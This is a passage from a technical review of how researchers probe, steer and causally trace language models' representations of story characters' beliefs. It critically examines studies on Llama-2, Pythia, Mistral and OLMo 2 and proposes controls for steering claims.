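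A better control tests whether a probe relies only on a specific cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead it to a correct answer. A state's position in the reasoning already helps predict this, so the study shuffled labels only among states at the same position. A probe that detected only position would do equally well on real and shuffled labels, but all 50 main probes did better on the real ones.

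This control wouldn't work for the four Noor cells. For example, when the statement is true and Noor missed the swap, the protagonist label is always "false", so shuffling labels within that group changes nothing. The control would work for the story with a third drink, where two statements share both cues but Noor believes only one of them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) similarly concludes that if two possible targets for a truth probe always coincide in the training data, only test cases where they differ can show which one the probe has learned.

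### Changing the prompt

Bortoletto and colleagues also changed the text around the statement in four ways that left the correct labels the same.

| Change | What the model reads | Effect on protagonist accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Ten meaningless tokens before the statement | Generally lower |
| Misleading statement | The statement, then one from another story, such as "The water valve is closed" | Lower in all models |
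| Time specification | "In the end" before the statement | Generally lower |
| Initial belief | A sentence in the story that gives Noor's original belief | Higher |

Oracle accuracy stayed high, falling only to about 95% with the misleading statement. The researchers had expected "In the end" to help, because a statement about oat milk is true at the start of the story and false at the end. They conclude that the models' representations of the all-knowing reader's view are robust, but their representations of other people's beliefs are brittle.

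The paper does not specify whether the researchers trained new probes for each kind of prompt. If they reused the original ones, the scores could have dropped even though the activations still contained the information in a slightly different form. For example, if the random tokens add the same vector d to every activation, the probe's score changes from x·W + b to x·W + b + d·W. If d·W is large, the probe gives the same answer every time, although the activations for "true" and "false" are as far apart as before. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports a milder shift of this kind. When the researchers moved a truth probe from plain text to a chat format, its offset changed but its direction still worked. Adjusting b would correct this kind of error.

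If the researchers trained new probes, the lower scores would mean that the protagonist label had become harder to extract with a weighted sum. Even then, the contrast with the oracle label might only reflect how strong the two signals were initially. A probe that is nearly always right usually has most examples far from its decision boundary, so a small disturbance changes few of its answers. A probe with 75% accuracy is likely to have many more examples close to the boundary, so the same disturbance can change more of its answers.

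The misleading prompt also changes which token the probe reads. The last token now belongs to the sentence about the water valve, so the probe can succeed only if the model has carried information about Noor's milk forward to an unrelated sentence. A model could represent Noor's belief well at the end of the relevant statement but not at the last token, where it may not be needed. Probing both positions would show whether the belief signal had weakened or had not been carried forward.

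Probes for things other than a character's beliefs can also be brittle. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that separate true from false medical answers. The probes mostly kept working when the style of language changed, but they failed on negated statements and when moved from one collection of exam questions to another.

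The higher accuracy with the initial-belief prompt is harder to explain as a problem with the probe. The added sentence appears whether or not Noor sees the swap, so it can't reveal the protagonist label by itself. The model may represent Noor's belief more reliably once the story has mentioned it. If so, accuracy on the original stories is low partly because the text does little to prompt the model to represent her belief, and it underestimates what the model can represent.

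## Choosing a model: how size and training change what can be decoded

Bortoletto and colleagues compared their 12 models to study whether a larger network, more training text or tuning makes a character's belief easier to decode. Probe scores from a single tuned model, such as Mistral-7B-Instruct, can't isolate any of these effects.

### Twelve models from two families

Six of the models are from Meta's Llama-2 family. They come in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), each with a base model and a chat model that had further training. The other six are Pythia models. Five are base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and one is an instruction-tuned model with 6.9 billion.

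Model size made little difference to probe accuracy on the oracle label, which rose from 95% on the smallest Pythia model to nearly 100% on larger ones. Accuracy on the protagonist label varied far more. It was about 80% for Llama-2-13B and about 60% for Pythia-12B. A probe that uses only the two separate cues can reach at most 75%. Llama's score is slightly above that limit, but Pythia's is well below it and so isn't evidence that the model represents the protagonist's belief.

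Chat tuning raised accuracy in decoding the protagonist's beliefs from Llama-2-7B by up to 29 points, putting it ahead of the untuned 13-billion-parameter model. The base version could have scored no more than 71%, so tuning moved it from below the 75% mark to above it. Tuning made little difference for Llama-2-70B.

The tuned Pythia model gained up to 26 points, but this figure is harder to interpret. Bortoletto and colleagues report that its accuracy was comparable to Pythia-12B's, about 60%. Subtracting 26 points puts the base version at about 34%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the gain may therefore come from reducing the kind of overfitting that pushed early-layer probes below chance.

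Bortoletto and colleagues also fitted curves to the accuracy of each model's best layer. With N as the number of weights, the two kinds of curve are

accuracy = a + b·log N (logarithmic)

accuracy = a + b·N (linear).

In a logarithmic relationship, every tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points. In a linear one, every extra billion weights does.

| Models | Curve | Number of models | Reported fit |
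|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 base | Logarithmic | 3 | R² = 0.98 |
| Llama-2 chat | Linear | 3 | R = 1.0 |
| Pythia base | Logarithmic | 5 | R² = 0.96 |

These fits are weaker evidence than they look. Each curve has two adjustable numbers, a and b, so it can pass exactly through any two points. With three models, only one point is left to test it. Even if accuracy were unrelated to size, three points would give an R² of at least 0.98 about 9% of the time. The linear fit is weaker evidence still, because the 7B and 13B models are close in size compared with the 70B model. If the two smaller chat models had identical accuracy and the largest did better by any amount, R would be 0.996. The Llama-2 results therefore can't show that base and chat models improve with size in different ways.

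The five Pythia models give better evidence of a steady rise, although the rise ends at about 60%. Comparing models by their best layer also slightly favours large ones, because a probe has more chances to do well by luck in Llama-2-70B's 80 layers than in Pythia-70M's six.

### Separating size, training text and tuning

The base models in each family were trained on the same amount of text, 300 billion tokens for Pythia and 2 trillion for Llama-2, so differences among base models in the same family mostly reflect size. Llama-2-13B and Pythia-12B are about the same size, and Bortoletto and colleagues think the gap between them is probably due to Llama-2 being trained on nearly seven times as much text. That is plausible, but the families also differ in design and in what text they were trained on.

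Tuning can mean supervised instruction tuning or preference training. In supervised instruction tuning, the model still learns by predicting text, but from instructions paired with good answers. Preference training uses comparisons between answers to make the model more likely to give the kind people prefer. One version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second model to predict people's preferences and uses its scores as a reward. Another, direct preference optimisation, trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

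The tuned Pythia model had only supervised tuning, so comparing it with its base version isolates the effect of that step. The Llama-2 chat models had both supervised tuning and preference training, and no pair among the 12 models isolates preference training. The difference between the gains of 29 and 26 points can't measure its effect either, because the two gains come from different model families.

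OLMo 2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, allows cleaner comparisons because its developers released copies of the models from many points in pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text, and after each stage of tuning. Two 2026 studies used these copies, but they mainly measured the models' answers and did not train belief probes.

### What larger models get right and wrong

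The broadest evidence on size also comes from models' answers. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models from five families on the 192 passages that researchers had given to GPT-3 in 2022. In 14 of the models, the probabilities the model gave the two locations depended significantly on whether the character had seen the object being moved. Average accuracy was 56.4%. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights, reached 74.5%, which matched GPT-3 but was below human accuracy.

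Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. Neither the amount of training text nor instruction tuning had a significant independent effect, and all three factors together accounted for 44% of the variation between models. However, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models did better than the 32-billion-parameter ones, and seven larger models that Trott and colleagues ran separately scored between 57.8% and 73.4%.

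They mainly wanted to find out how much of people's false-belief reasoning the statistics of language could explain, and they used the models to measure what a learner can pick up from text. What the character had seen affected people's answers more than any model's, and no model's probabilities fully accounted for this effect in people.

The statistics better explained the effect of wording seen in GPT-3. People and, on average, the 41 models also chose the object's old location more often after "thinks", and the size of the human effect was in the middle of the models' range. This may be because people tend to say "thinks" when a belief may be wrong and "knows" when it is right, an association that a learner could pick up from text. These conclusions apply to the models tested, and a stronger model trained on text might come closer to people. Also, 21 of the 41 models had been instruction-tuned,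 so they did not learn from ordinary text alone.

The effect of "thinks" can make a model look more capable than it is. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave the same passages to 17 open models. The table shows their results for OLMo 2 at the end of pretraining. The last row is the average of the four conditions.

| Condition and wording | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
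|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "thinks" | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| False belief, "goes to get" | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| True belief, "thinks" | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| Average | 52% | 57% | 64% | 73% |

When the sentence contains "thinks", the 13-billion-weight model seems nearly perfect on false beliefs, but it also wrongly gives the old location in 81% of the stories where the character saw the move. The average rises with size, though much less steeply than the first row. A researcher choosing a model to probe therefore also needs its scores on true beliefs.

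In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used the passages to test OLMo 2 and Pythia models over the course of pretraining. The Pythia models stayed at chance whatever their size, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 model, although it was trained on far more text than Pythia. Only the 7- and 13-billion-weight OLMo 2 models improved, and they did so late in pretraining. Performance seems to improve only when a model has both enough weights and enough training text. This may be why Trott and colleagues found no separate effect of training text, since their analysis did not allow that effect to depend on model size.

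Even the 13-billion-weight model tracked the story inconsistently. It usually identified where the object was at the start and end, but it had trouble naming the character who first put it there. The main character's ignorance also influenced its answers about the other character, who had moved the object and knew where it was.

Pythia's failure on these passages also limits what can be concluded from the probing results. Half of the 12 models that Bortoletto and colleagues compared are Pythia models, which may not be able to do the task at any of the sizes tested. Their low protagonist scores are therefore weak evidence of how a more capable model of the same size would represent beliefs.

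### The change between 3 and 7 billion weights

Steele and colleagues found a sharper effect of size with their selective-visibility stories, in which Carol sees only one of two people paint a cup. Three models with 7 billion weights solved the stories whether Carol saw the first painter or the second, but three with about 3 billion failed. Of these smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards the last colour, Pythia-2.8B relied on it entirely, and Falcon3-3B was unreliable in both cases.

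The six models came from five families, and only in Qwen did the change appear within a single family. The other models differed in training as well as size. Pythia-2.8B may have failed because it was trained on too little text, since larger Pythia models also fail on the passages used by Rivière and colleagues.

The boundary also depends partly on how the researcher prompts the model. When Steele and colleagues put four solved examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy stayed at 87%, but its answers no longer depended on the order of the painters. The examples helped less with stories that state both a believed colour and a different true colour. They raised a 7-billion-weight base model's accuracy on belief questions to 95%, but led the 3-billion-weight model to rely on the order of the clauses.

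Steele and colleagues conclude that the smaller model can already work out a belief from what a character saw, but can't keep a belief separate from a conflicting fact. The first claim is less certain than the second, because four examples might just teach the model to copy the colour that goes with the name after "sees".

### Does tuning create the representation?

A tuned model might do better because tuning gave it a new representation of beliefs, or because tuning made an existing one easier to use. Steele and colleagues favour the second explanation for first-order beliefs. Their 7-billion-parameter base model answered well without tuning when given examples, and the small part of its activations that held the attributed colour closely matched the corresponding part in the tuned version.

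Answering questions about second-order beliefs doesn't always require tuning. Without examples, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B answered 9% of these questions correctly and the tuned version 94%, but the base model reached 100% when a prompt took it through the reasoning step by step. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, also found that attention heads involved in reporting a character's stated belief form during Pythia-1B's pretraining, before any tuning.

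The probing results seem to support the opposite view. If the base version of Llama-2-7B already represented Noor's belief but didn't use it in its answers, a probe should have found it. The 29-point gain means that tuning changed the activations themselves, or at least made the information easier for a linear probe to read.

The two sets of results may still be compatible. If the prompt doesn't ask about Noor, a base model may not infer her belief. A chat model has been trained to respond to what users write, so it may be more likely to assess the statement against the whole story. Tuning would then mainly affect when a model infers a belief, rather than whether it can. Researchers could test this by adding solved examples and a question about Noor's belief to the prompt, then probing both versions again. If the gap between them shrank, elicitation would explain much of the original gain.

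The OLMo 2 results are consistent with tuning having a limited effect. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that supervised tuning and direct preference optimisation somewhat improved the smaller models' answers about false beliefs and had the least effect on the largest model. Similarly, chat tuning made little difference to the probes on Llama-2-70B. For true beliefs, tuning mostly had no effect, but it clearly worsened the largest model's answers. These gains and losses would partly cancel out, which may help explain why Trott and colleagues found no overall benefit.

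### Reasoning models and frontier models

The evidence is mixed on whether models handle beliefs better when they reason in writing before they answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on three benchmarks. Its most informative comparison uses Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights. On HiToM, which nests beliefs up to four levels deep, reasoning lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 56% to 48% but raised the 32-billion-parameter model's from 59% to 68%. Reasoning lowered both models' scores on a second benchmark and raised them on the third.

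Gong and colleagues blame excessive reasoning for many of the failures, partly because DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. But they also limited responses to 2,048 tokens wherever they could adjust the setting, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, so some responses may have reached the limit before giving an answer. This would also help explain why the smaller Qwen3 model rose to 71% when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* takes a more favourable view of reasoning.

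Written reasoning also makes probes harder to interpret. Once a model has written that Noor missed the swap and still expects oat milk, a probe on any later word may only be detecting that sentence. Probing at the end of the story, before the reasoning starts, avoids this problem but misses any belief the model works out only while writing.

No published study appears to have probed a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, for a character's beliefs. Steele and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 solved the selective-visibility stories without error, but the researchers had access only to the models' answers. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT, Gemini and Claude models only on their answers, and studied the internal activity of open models. Van Duijn and colleagues' October 2026 review of the evidence on belief representations relied on probes of Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B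 and the Llama-2 and Pythia models. The largest of these, Llama-2-70B, dates from 2023.

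## Steering a model along a belief direction

Probes did better on false beliefs than Mistral's own answers did. If the model holds information it doesn't use, pushing its activations along a probe's direction might improve its answers. Zhu and colleagues tried this on Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat. Bortoletto and colleagues later compared two steering methods on their 12 models.

### Two ways to make a direction

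Inference-time intervention reuses the probes on single attention heads. Other researchers had designed it to make models answer more truthfully. The researcher picks the K heads whose probes are most accurate on validation examples, then adds a fixed vector to the output of each one while the model writes its answer. The residual stream after layer ℓ becomes

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + Σₕ Qₕ [Attₕ(Pₕ x(ℓ)) + α σₕ θₕ].

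Here Pₕ maps the residual stream into the smaller space of head h, Attₕ is the head's usual computation, and Qₕ maps the result back. In the last term, which does the steering, θₕ is the direction of the probe's weights, σₕ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α sets the strength. For heads outside the chosen K, θₕ is zero. Bortoletto and colleagues mostly used strengths of 10 to 20. If θₕ has length 1, this shifts each chosen head's activations by 10 to 20 standard deviations, probably much further than ordinary text would.

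Contrastive activation addition needs no probes. The researcher pairs each story with a completion that shows the wanted behaviour and one that does not, and averages the difference in the residual stream:

v(ℓ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [a(ℓ)(storyᵢ, wantedᵢ) − a(ℓ)(storyᵢ, unwantedᵢ)].

The researcher then adds αv(ℓ) at one layer, at every word position after the prompt.

For Llama-2-70B, the first method needs 5,120 probes, one per head, and the second needs 80 vectors, one per layer. Both sets contain 655,360 numbers (5,120 × 128 and 80 × 8,192), but averaging is simpler than training. With either method, the researcher still has to run the model on every example, then search for a good steering strength and the best heads or layer.

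What the average difference picks out depends on the pairs. Suppose that the activation after a statement about Noor's pitcher is

a = m + w·u + s·t + p·q,

where w, s and p are +1 or −1 and record whether the statement is true, whether Noor saw the swap and whether she believes the statement. The vectors u, t and q carry these three facts, and m is everything else. If the wanted completion is always the one that Noor believes, the difference is

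- 2q + 2u when she sees the swap, because her belief is true
- 2q − 2u when she misses it, because her belief is false.

If the pairs include equal numbers of both versions, the average is 2q, because truth and perceptual access cancel out. If they include only false-belief stories, the average is 2q − 2u, which pushes the model towards "false in the story" even if q is zero. Bortoletto and colleagues give "the true belief" as an example of a wanted completion, so it is unclear which pairs they used. Even with balanced pairs, q may be broader than belief. Noor's belief is also the correct answer to a question about what she believes, so the vector could simply favour correct answers.

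### What steering did to Mistral and DeepSeek

Zhu and colleagues tested both models on 100 BigToM stories, each in a true-belief and a false-belief version, with two answer options, (a) and (b). They used the first method with four kinds of direction. The protagonist direction points towards "Noor believes this", and the reversed oracle direction points away from "this is true". The joint direction comes from the four-class probe and points towards "Noor believes this, but it is false". Random directions served as a control. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to forward-belief questions, and "both" is the percentage of stories in which the model got both versions right.

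| Direction | Mistral: true belief | False belief | Both | DeepSeek: true belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Protagonist | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Reversed oracle | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Joint | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering along the joint direction doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs by 10 points. DeepSeek's accuracy on false beliefs rose by 27 points, but it got both versions right in only one more story, a smaller gain than with random directions.

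The false-belief score can rise just because the model answers with the outdated state more often. Subtracting the "both" score from each of the other two shows how many stories the model got right in only one version.

| | Both right | Only true belief right | Only false belief right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no steering | 31 | 64 | 2 | 3 |
| Mistral, joint direction | 58 | 27 | 8 | 7 |
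| DeepSeek, no steering | 37 | 36 | 10 | 17 |
| DeepSeek, joint direction | 38 | 25 | 36 | 1 |

The number of stories in which DeepSeek got only the false-belief answer right rose from 10 to 36. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from answers that favoured the outdated state whether or not the character knew about the change.

Mistral's results are better, but a push that has nothing to do with Noor could still produce them. Let d be the log of the ratio of the probability of "oat milk" to that of "almond milk", so the model answers "oat" when d is above zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that d is −1 when Noor misses the swap and −5 when she sees it. The model answers "almond" both times. Adding 3 to both values gives 2 and −2, which makes both answers right. Adding 6 gives 5 and 1, which makes the true-belief answer wrong. The same amount is added in both versions, so the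 difference of 4 between them was there before steering. Mistral's rise from 31 to 58 is therefore good evidence that the model already distinguished the two versions in many stories where it gave the same answer to both, but weaker evidence that the joint direction represents belief.

The result for the reversed oracle direction supports this reading. Its probes learned only whether a statement is true in the story, but it still raised Mistral's "both" score by 10 points, more than a third of the joint direction's gain. The protagonist direction had almost no effect on Mistral. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a strong oracle signal may have overpowered it. Another possible reason is that "Noor believes this" does not favour either option by itself. The two directions that worked on Mistral both include "false in the story", which singles out the outdated state.

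### What the changed answers look like

Zhu and colleagues list every forward-belief answer that steering along the joint direction changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Of the 59 such changes on DeepSeek, 56 go from option (b) to option (a), and 48 go towards the outdated state. Steering seems to have pushed this model towards option (a) as well as towards outdated answers, and all 59 changes fit at least one of these explanations.

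There is no such preference in Mistral's 33 gains on false beliefs, where the right option was (a) 18 times and (b) 15 times. But in 13 of the 33, the unsteered model had already written out the right belief next to the wrong letter. In one story, a fisherman named Kofi does not notice an approaching storm. Unsteered, Mistral chose the letter for "there is a storm approaching", then wrote that Kofi believes the weather is perfect for sailing "(but he is wrong)". If these 13 answers had counted as correct, Mistral's unsteered accuracy would have been at least 46%. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the model choosing the letter that matches the belief it writes out.

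The losses on true beliefs are also slightly overstated, because three of the ten answers newly marked incorrect contain the right letter followed by unrelated text. The other seven switched to the outdated state.

About ten of Mistral's corrected answers include a remark about time, such as "(before the power outage)", and so do some of its new errors. In one story, Hiro watches the wind snap branches off his bonsai, but the steered model answers that he believes the tree has overgrown branches, and adds "(initially)". Steering may work partly by making Mistral answer about an earlier moment in the story. That would improve its answers about false beliefs but worsen those about true ones, which is also what a push towards outdated states would do.

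### Strength, transfer and side effects

As Zhu and colleagues increased α on Mistral, accuracy on false beliefs rose consistently and accuracy on true beliefs fell slightly. Part of the fall came from invalid answers, which did not follow the required format or did not commit to an option. Steering 16 heads gave the steadiest results. Stronger steering could shift enough probability between the two answer letters to reverse the model's choice.

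A curve like this confirms that the direction influences the answer, but a push towards the outdated state would give a similar curve. The comparison with random directions can also be uneven, because the size of the push is α times the activations' standard deviation along the direction being tested. If activations vary less along a random direction, the same α gives a smaller push.

Zhu and colleagues then applied the joint direction from the forward-belief task to forward-action and backward-belief questions.

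| Task and model | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward action, Mistral | 92 → 90 | 30 → 40 | 26 → 33 |
| Forward action, DeepSeek | 77 → 75 | 48 → 57 | 31 → 37 |
| Backward belief, Mistral | 91 → 73 | 22 → 38 | 16 → 22 |
| Backward belief, DeepSeek | 64 → 57 | 50 → 57 | 29 → 28 |

Transfer worked best for actions, where both models improved on pairs and lost only two points on true beliefs. On backward-belief questions, the models mostly made fewer errors of one kind but more of another. When the researchers trained new probes for each task, Mistral's "both" score on backward beliefs rose much further, from 16 to 41, but its true-belief accuracy fell from 91% to 61%.

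The researchers take the transfer as evidence that the directions are general representations of belief. But all three tasks contrast the same outdated and current states, so a direction that only pushed the model towards the outdated state would also transfer. The researchers also measured which words in a story most affect the activations along the direction, and found that they describe the character's desire and first action, the event that changes the object, and whether the character noticed. A reader needs these facts to work out the belief, but they also include the two separate cues that could produce the direction without any representation of belief.

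The joint direction also carried over to the ToMi stories. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 63.8% to 71.0%, while its accuracy on all questions rose only from 66.0% to 67.9%. Steering along random directions slightly lowered both scores.

Mistral's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, rose only from 57.5% to 57.7%. Its scores on three language tests changed by about one point or less. These results are evidence against a general push towards false answers, which should have lowered the MMLU score. They don't rule out a push towards outdated states, because the test questions don't describe changing situations.

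### Larger gains on Llama-2, and a problem with the answer letters

Bortoletto and colleagues ran both methods on the same split of the BigToM stories. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the two options instead of letting it write an answer. The table shows the percentage of correct forward-belief answers for true beliefs, false beliefs and both.

| Model | No steering | Inference-time intervention | Contrastive activation addition |
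|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44 / 44 / 44 | 44 / 44 / 44 | 66 / 71 / 54 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 56 / 56 / 55 | 58 / 58 / 57 | 70 / 72 / 57 |
| Llama-2-13B | 52 / 44 / 35 | 52 / 45 / 35 | 85 / 88 / 66 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 84 / 56 / 47 | 84 / 65 / 59 | 97 / 94 / 91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 90 / 87 / 78 | 90 / 90 / 78 | 99 / 97 / 95 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 69 / 75 / 56 | 69 / 76 / 59 | 92 / 97 / 89 |

Llama-2-7B's three identical scores are suspicious. If a model gets 44% of stories right in each condition and 44% right in both conditions at once, it must get the same stories right whatever the character saw. Llama-2-7B also scored 44/44/44 on the action and backward-belief questions, and Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B did so on all three tasks. Four models are very unlikely to have independently got the same 44% of stories right.

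Answer order would explain the pattern. In all 16 stories for which Zhu and colleagues list both versions, the correct answer has the same letter in both. For example, the correct answer in one story is always (a), which is "ripe mangoes" when Ravi misses the monkey that eats them and "no ripe mangoes" when he sees it. A model that always chose the same letter would get both versions of a story right or both wrong. If one letter is correct in 44 of the 100 stories, a model that always chose it would score 44/44/44, and a model that always chose the other would score 56/56/56, close to Llama-2-7B-chat's 56/56/55.

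Inference-time intervention changed Llama-2-7B's scores on action questions from 44/44/44 to 54/54/54, and it had the same effect on several Pythia models. Switching from always answering with one letter to always answering with the other would have much the same effect, so the 10-point gain may not reflect better belief reasoning. This explanation isn't exact, since 44 and 54 add up to 98, which leaves two stories unaccounted for. The "both" score also provides less protection against guessing than it seems to, because two independent guesses would both be right 25% of the time, but a fixed letter gets 44% or 56%. Contrastive activation addition brought the two 7-billion-parameter models to only 54% and 57%, about what a fixed letter would achieve.

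The other models did far better. Llama-2-13B-chat improved from 56% to 94% on false beliefs and from 84% to 97% on true beliefs, and it got both right in 91% of stories. Steering that only pushed the model towards outdated answers, or towards one answer letter, couldn't raise both scores. All three results come from steering at layer 12 with strength 1.

For most models, the steering strength and layer differ from one score to the next. Llama-2-70B's 99% comes from layer 16, its 97% from layer 19 and its 95% from layer 18, so a single setting may not achieve all three. The settings also include a strength of zero, which is listed for many scores that did not change. This suggests that the researchers reported the best setting for each score, in which case steering could never appear to lower a score. The "both" column is the most informative, because a model has to get both versions right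 under the same setting. The larger models' gains in that column are too big to come mainly from choosing the best of many settings.

The vectors from forward-belief stories also transferred to other question types, raising Llama-2-13B-chat's "both" score from 38% to 54% on action questions and from 31% to 87% on backward-belief questions. On backward-belief questions, the model scored 97% for true beliefs and 94% for false ones, well above people's scores. These higher scores don't necessarily mean that the model makes the same inferences as people.

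Bortoletto and colleagues say their vectors isolate the direction for taking another agent's perspective. The results for the larger models fit that description, but they also fit a vector that favours whichever option correctly answers the question. Asking the model what the pitcher really contains would help distinguish these explanations. If Noor wrongly believes it contains oat milk, a vector for her belief might move the answer towards oat milk, while a vector for correct answers would favour almond milk, the true contents. The study does not include this test or report a comparison with random vectors.

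The paper reports a control using random-event stories, in which nothing relevant changes, and steering raised accuracy on them for all 12 models. But each model's scores on these stories are identical to its ordinary true-belief scores, with and without steering, so the control doesn't provide a separate check.

### Steering models that watch videos

*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* applied inference-time intervention to models that take images or video as well as text. For this, the study created GridToM, a set of 1,296 short videos with matching descriptions. Two characters move between three rooms on a small grid, and a character cannot perceive what happens beyond a closed door. In the true-belief version, the door stays open. The models received seven frames from each video.

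Before steering, some models had the opposite bias to Mistral's. Given video and text, GPT-4o answered every false-belief question correctly but only 6.2% of the true-belief questions, while people scored 99.9% on both. It seems to have treated nearly every story as a false-belief story. Steering a model like this towards the current state would look like better belief tracking.

The study trained its probes to separate correct examples from incorrect ones, which could have the wrong perspective or the wrong conclusion. The probes may therefore have succeeded on LLaVA-Next-Video partly by detecting whose perspective the input showed. The table gives first-order results for the two steered models with video and text.

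| Model | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video-7B | 53.2 → 63.8 | 42.8 → 51.6 | 0.8 → 22.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 26.6 → 60.4 | 97.0 → 97.4 | 23.6 → 31.2 |

LLaVA's "both" score rose by 21 points, but guessing at random on each question would give 25%. Without steering, the model was right in exactly one version of about 94% of the pairs, as expected if it ignored the door and gave the same answer to both versions. Steering could raise the "both" score towards 25% just by making the answers less consistent. This is a likely explanation for the video-only results, where "both" rose from 0.4% to 16.4% while accuracy in each condition stayed close to 50%. With video and text, the rise in accuracy to 63.8% on true beliefs suggests some real improvement as well.

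The steered scores for Qwen2-VL can't all be right. A model that correctly answers 60.4% of the true-belief set and 97.4% of the other must get both right in at least 57.8% of pairs, but the paper reports 31.2%. A true-belief score of 33.8% would be consistent with that figure, and the paper gives 33.8 as the gain. If the score and the gain were mixed up, the actual gain was about 7 points.

Steering towards the omniscient perspective had a smaller effect than steering towards the protagonist's. The models gave no invalid answers until the highest steering strength, at which every answer was invalid.

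### Controls for a steering claim

A researcher who wants to show that a direction represents a character's belief can use the following checks.

- **Score pairs of stories.** Report how often the model gets both versions right, only one right or neither right, and count invalid answers separately.
- **Swap the options.** Ask every question with the answers in both orders, or drop the letters and compare the probabilities of "oat" and "almond".
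- **Ask about reality under the same steering.** The answer to "What does the pitcher contain?" should not move to oat milk.
- **Include two outdated states.** In the story with a third drink, a push towards Noor's belief should favour almond milk, while a push towards false or earlier states could favour oat milk just as much.
- **Steer with the simpler cues.** Train directions for "false in the story" and "did not see the change", and test whether either one, or their sum, works as well as the belief direction.
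- **Match the random directions.** Use many of them, in the same heads or layer, with the same absolute size.
- **Reverse the direction.** If pushing either way changes the answers in the same manner, the cause is probably general disruption.
- **Fix the settings in advance.** Choose the heads, layer and strength on separate stories, then use one setting for every condition and show the results at other strengths, including any losses.
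- **Change the kind of story.** Apply the same direction, without refitting it, to stories with different wording and a different order of events.

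## Tracing how a model looks up a character's belief

Steering can show that a direction influences a model's answer, but not how the model reaches it. Prakash and colleagues tried to work out the steps in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, using their CausalToM stories about characters who fill containers with drinks. They concluded that the model labels each character, container and drink by its order in the story, then uses these labels to find the right drink when it reaches the question. They call this retrieval a lookback.

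### Predicting the effect of a swap

An interchange intervention can show where a model holds information that affects its answer, but it doesn't by itself show what that information is. In an early experiment, Prakash and colleagues asked a model what Bob believes in a story that never mentions him, and it answered "unknown". When they inserted the activations for Bob's name from a story that does mention him, the answer changed to "beer". They made such swaps at every layer and found that the activations at the last word of the prompt first carry information about the character and container, then carry the drink instead in later layers.

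The researchers used a method called causal abstraction to find out what form the information takes. In this method, a researcher first writes an algorithm that could solve the task, then calculates what it would answer if one of its variables took its value from a different story. The researcher then replaces the corresponding activations in the model with those from the other story. If the model gives the same answer as the algorithm, this is evidence that those activations do the same job as the variable.

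Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the model and the algorithm agree:

accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ [model's answer after swap i = algorithm's answer after swap i],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. Each test used 80 pairs of stories. Even if all 80 swaps succeed, the true success rate could be as low as about 96%. Prakash and colleagues used only stories that the model answered correctly, so their results describe how it succeeds and not why it sometimes fails.

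Swapping a whole activation vector transfers everything the model holds at that position. To find the smaller part that matters, Prakash and colleagues used a technique called desiderata-based component masking. They recorded activations from 500 stories and used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to find a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and so on that describe them. A mask assigns each direction a value mᵢ, which is 1 if the swap includes that direction and 0 if it does not. The new activation is

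h_new = W·h_donor + (I − W)·h_recipient, with W = Σᵢ mᵢ vᵢvᵢᵀ.

Here I is the identity matrix, so the swap replaces the selected directions and leaves the rest alone. During training, the mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the training minimises

L = −(score of the predicted answer) + λ Σᵢ mᵢ.

The first term rewards directions that produce the predicted answer, and the second penalises using many directions. The researchers trained each mask on 80 pairs of stories and checked it on another 80.

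Each mask is trained to produce the predicted answer, so its success is weak evidence by itself. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, cite a warning by Denis Sutter and colleagues that an unrestricted mapping can make any network appear to implement any algorithm. The masks are less prone to this problem because they can only keep or drop fixed directions. The main experiments also worked when swapping whole activation vectors, which requires no training.

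### Ordering IDs and the two lookups

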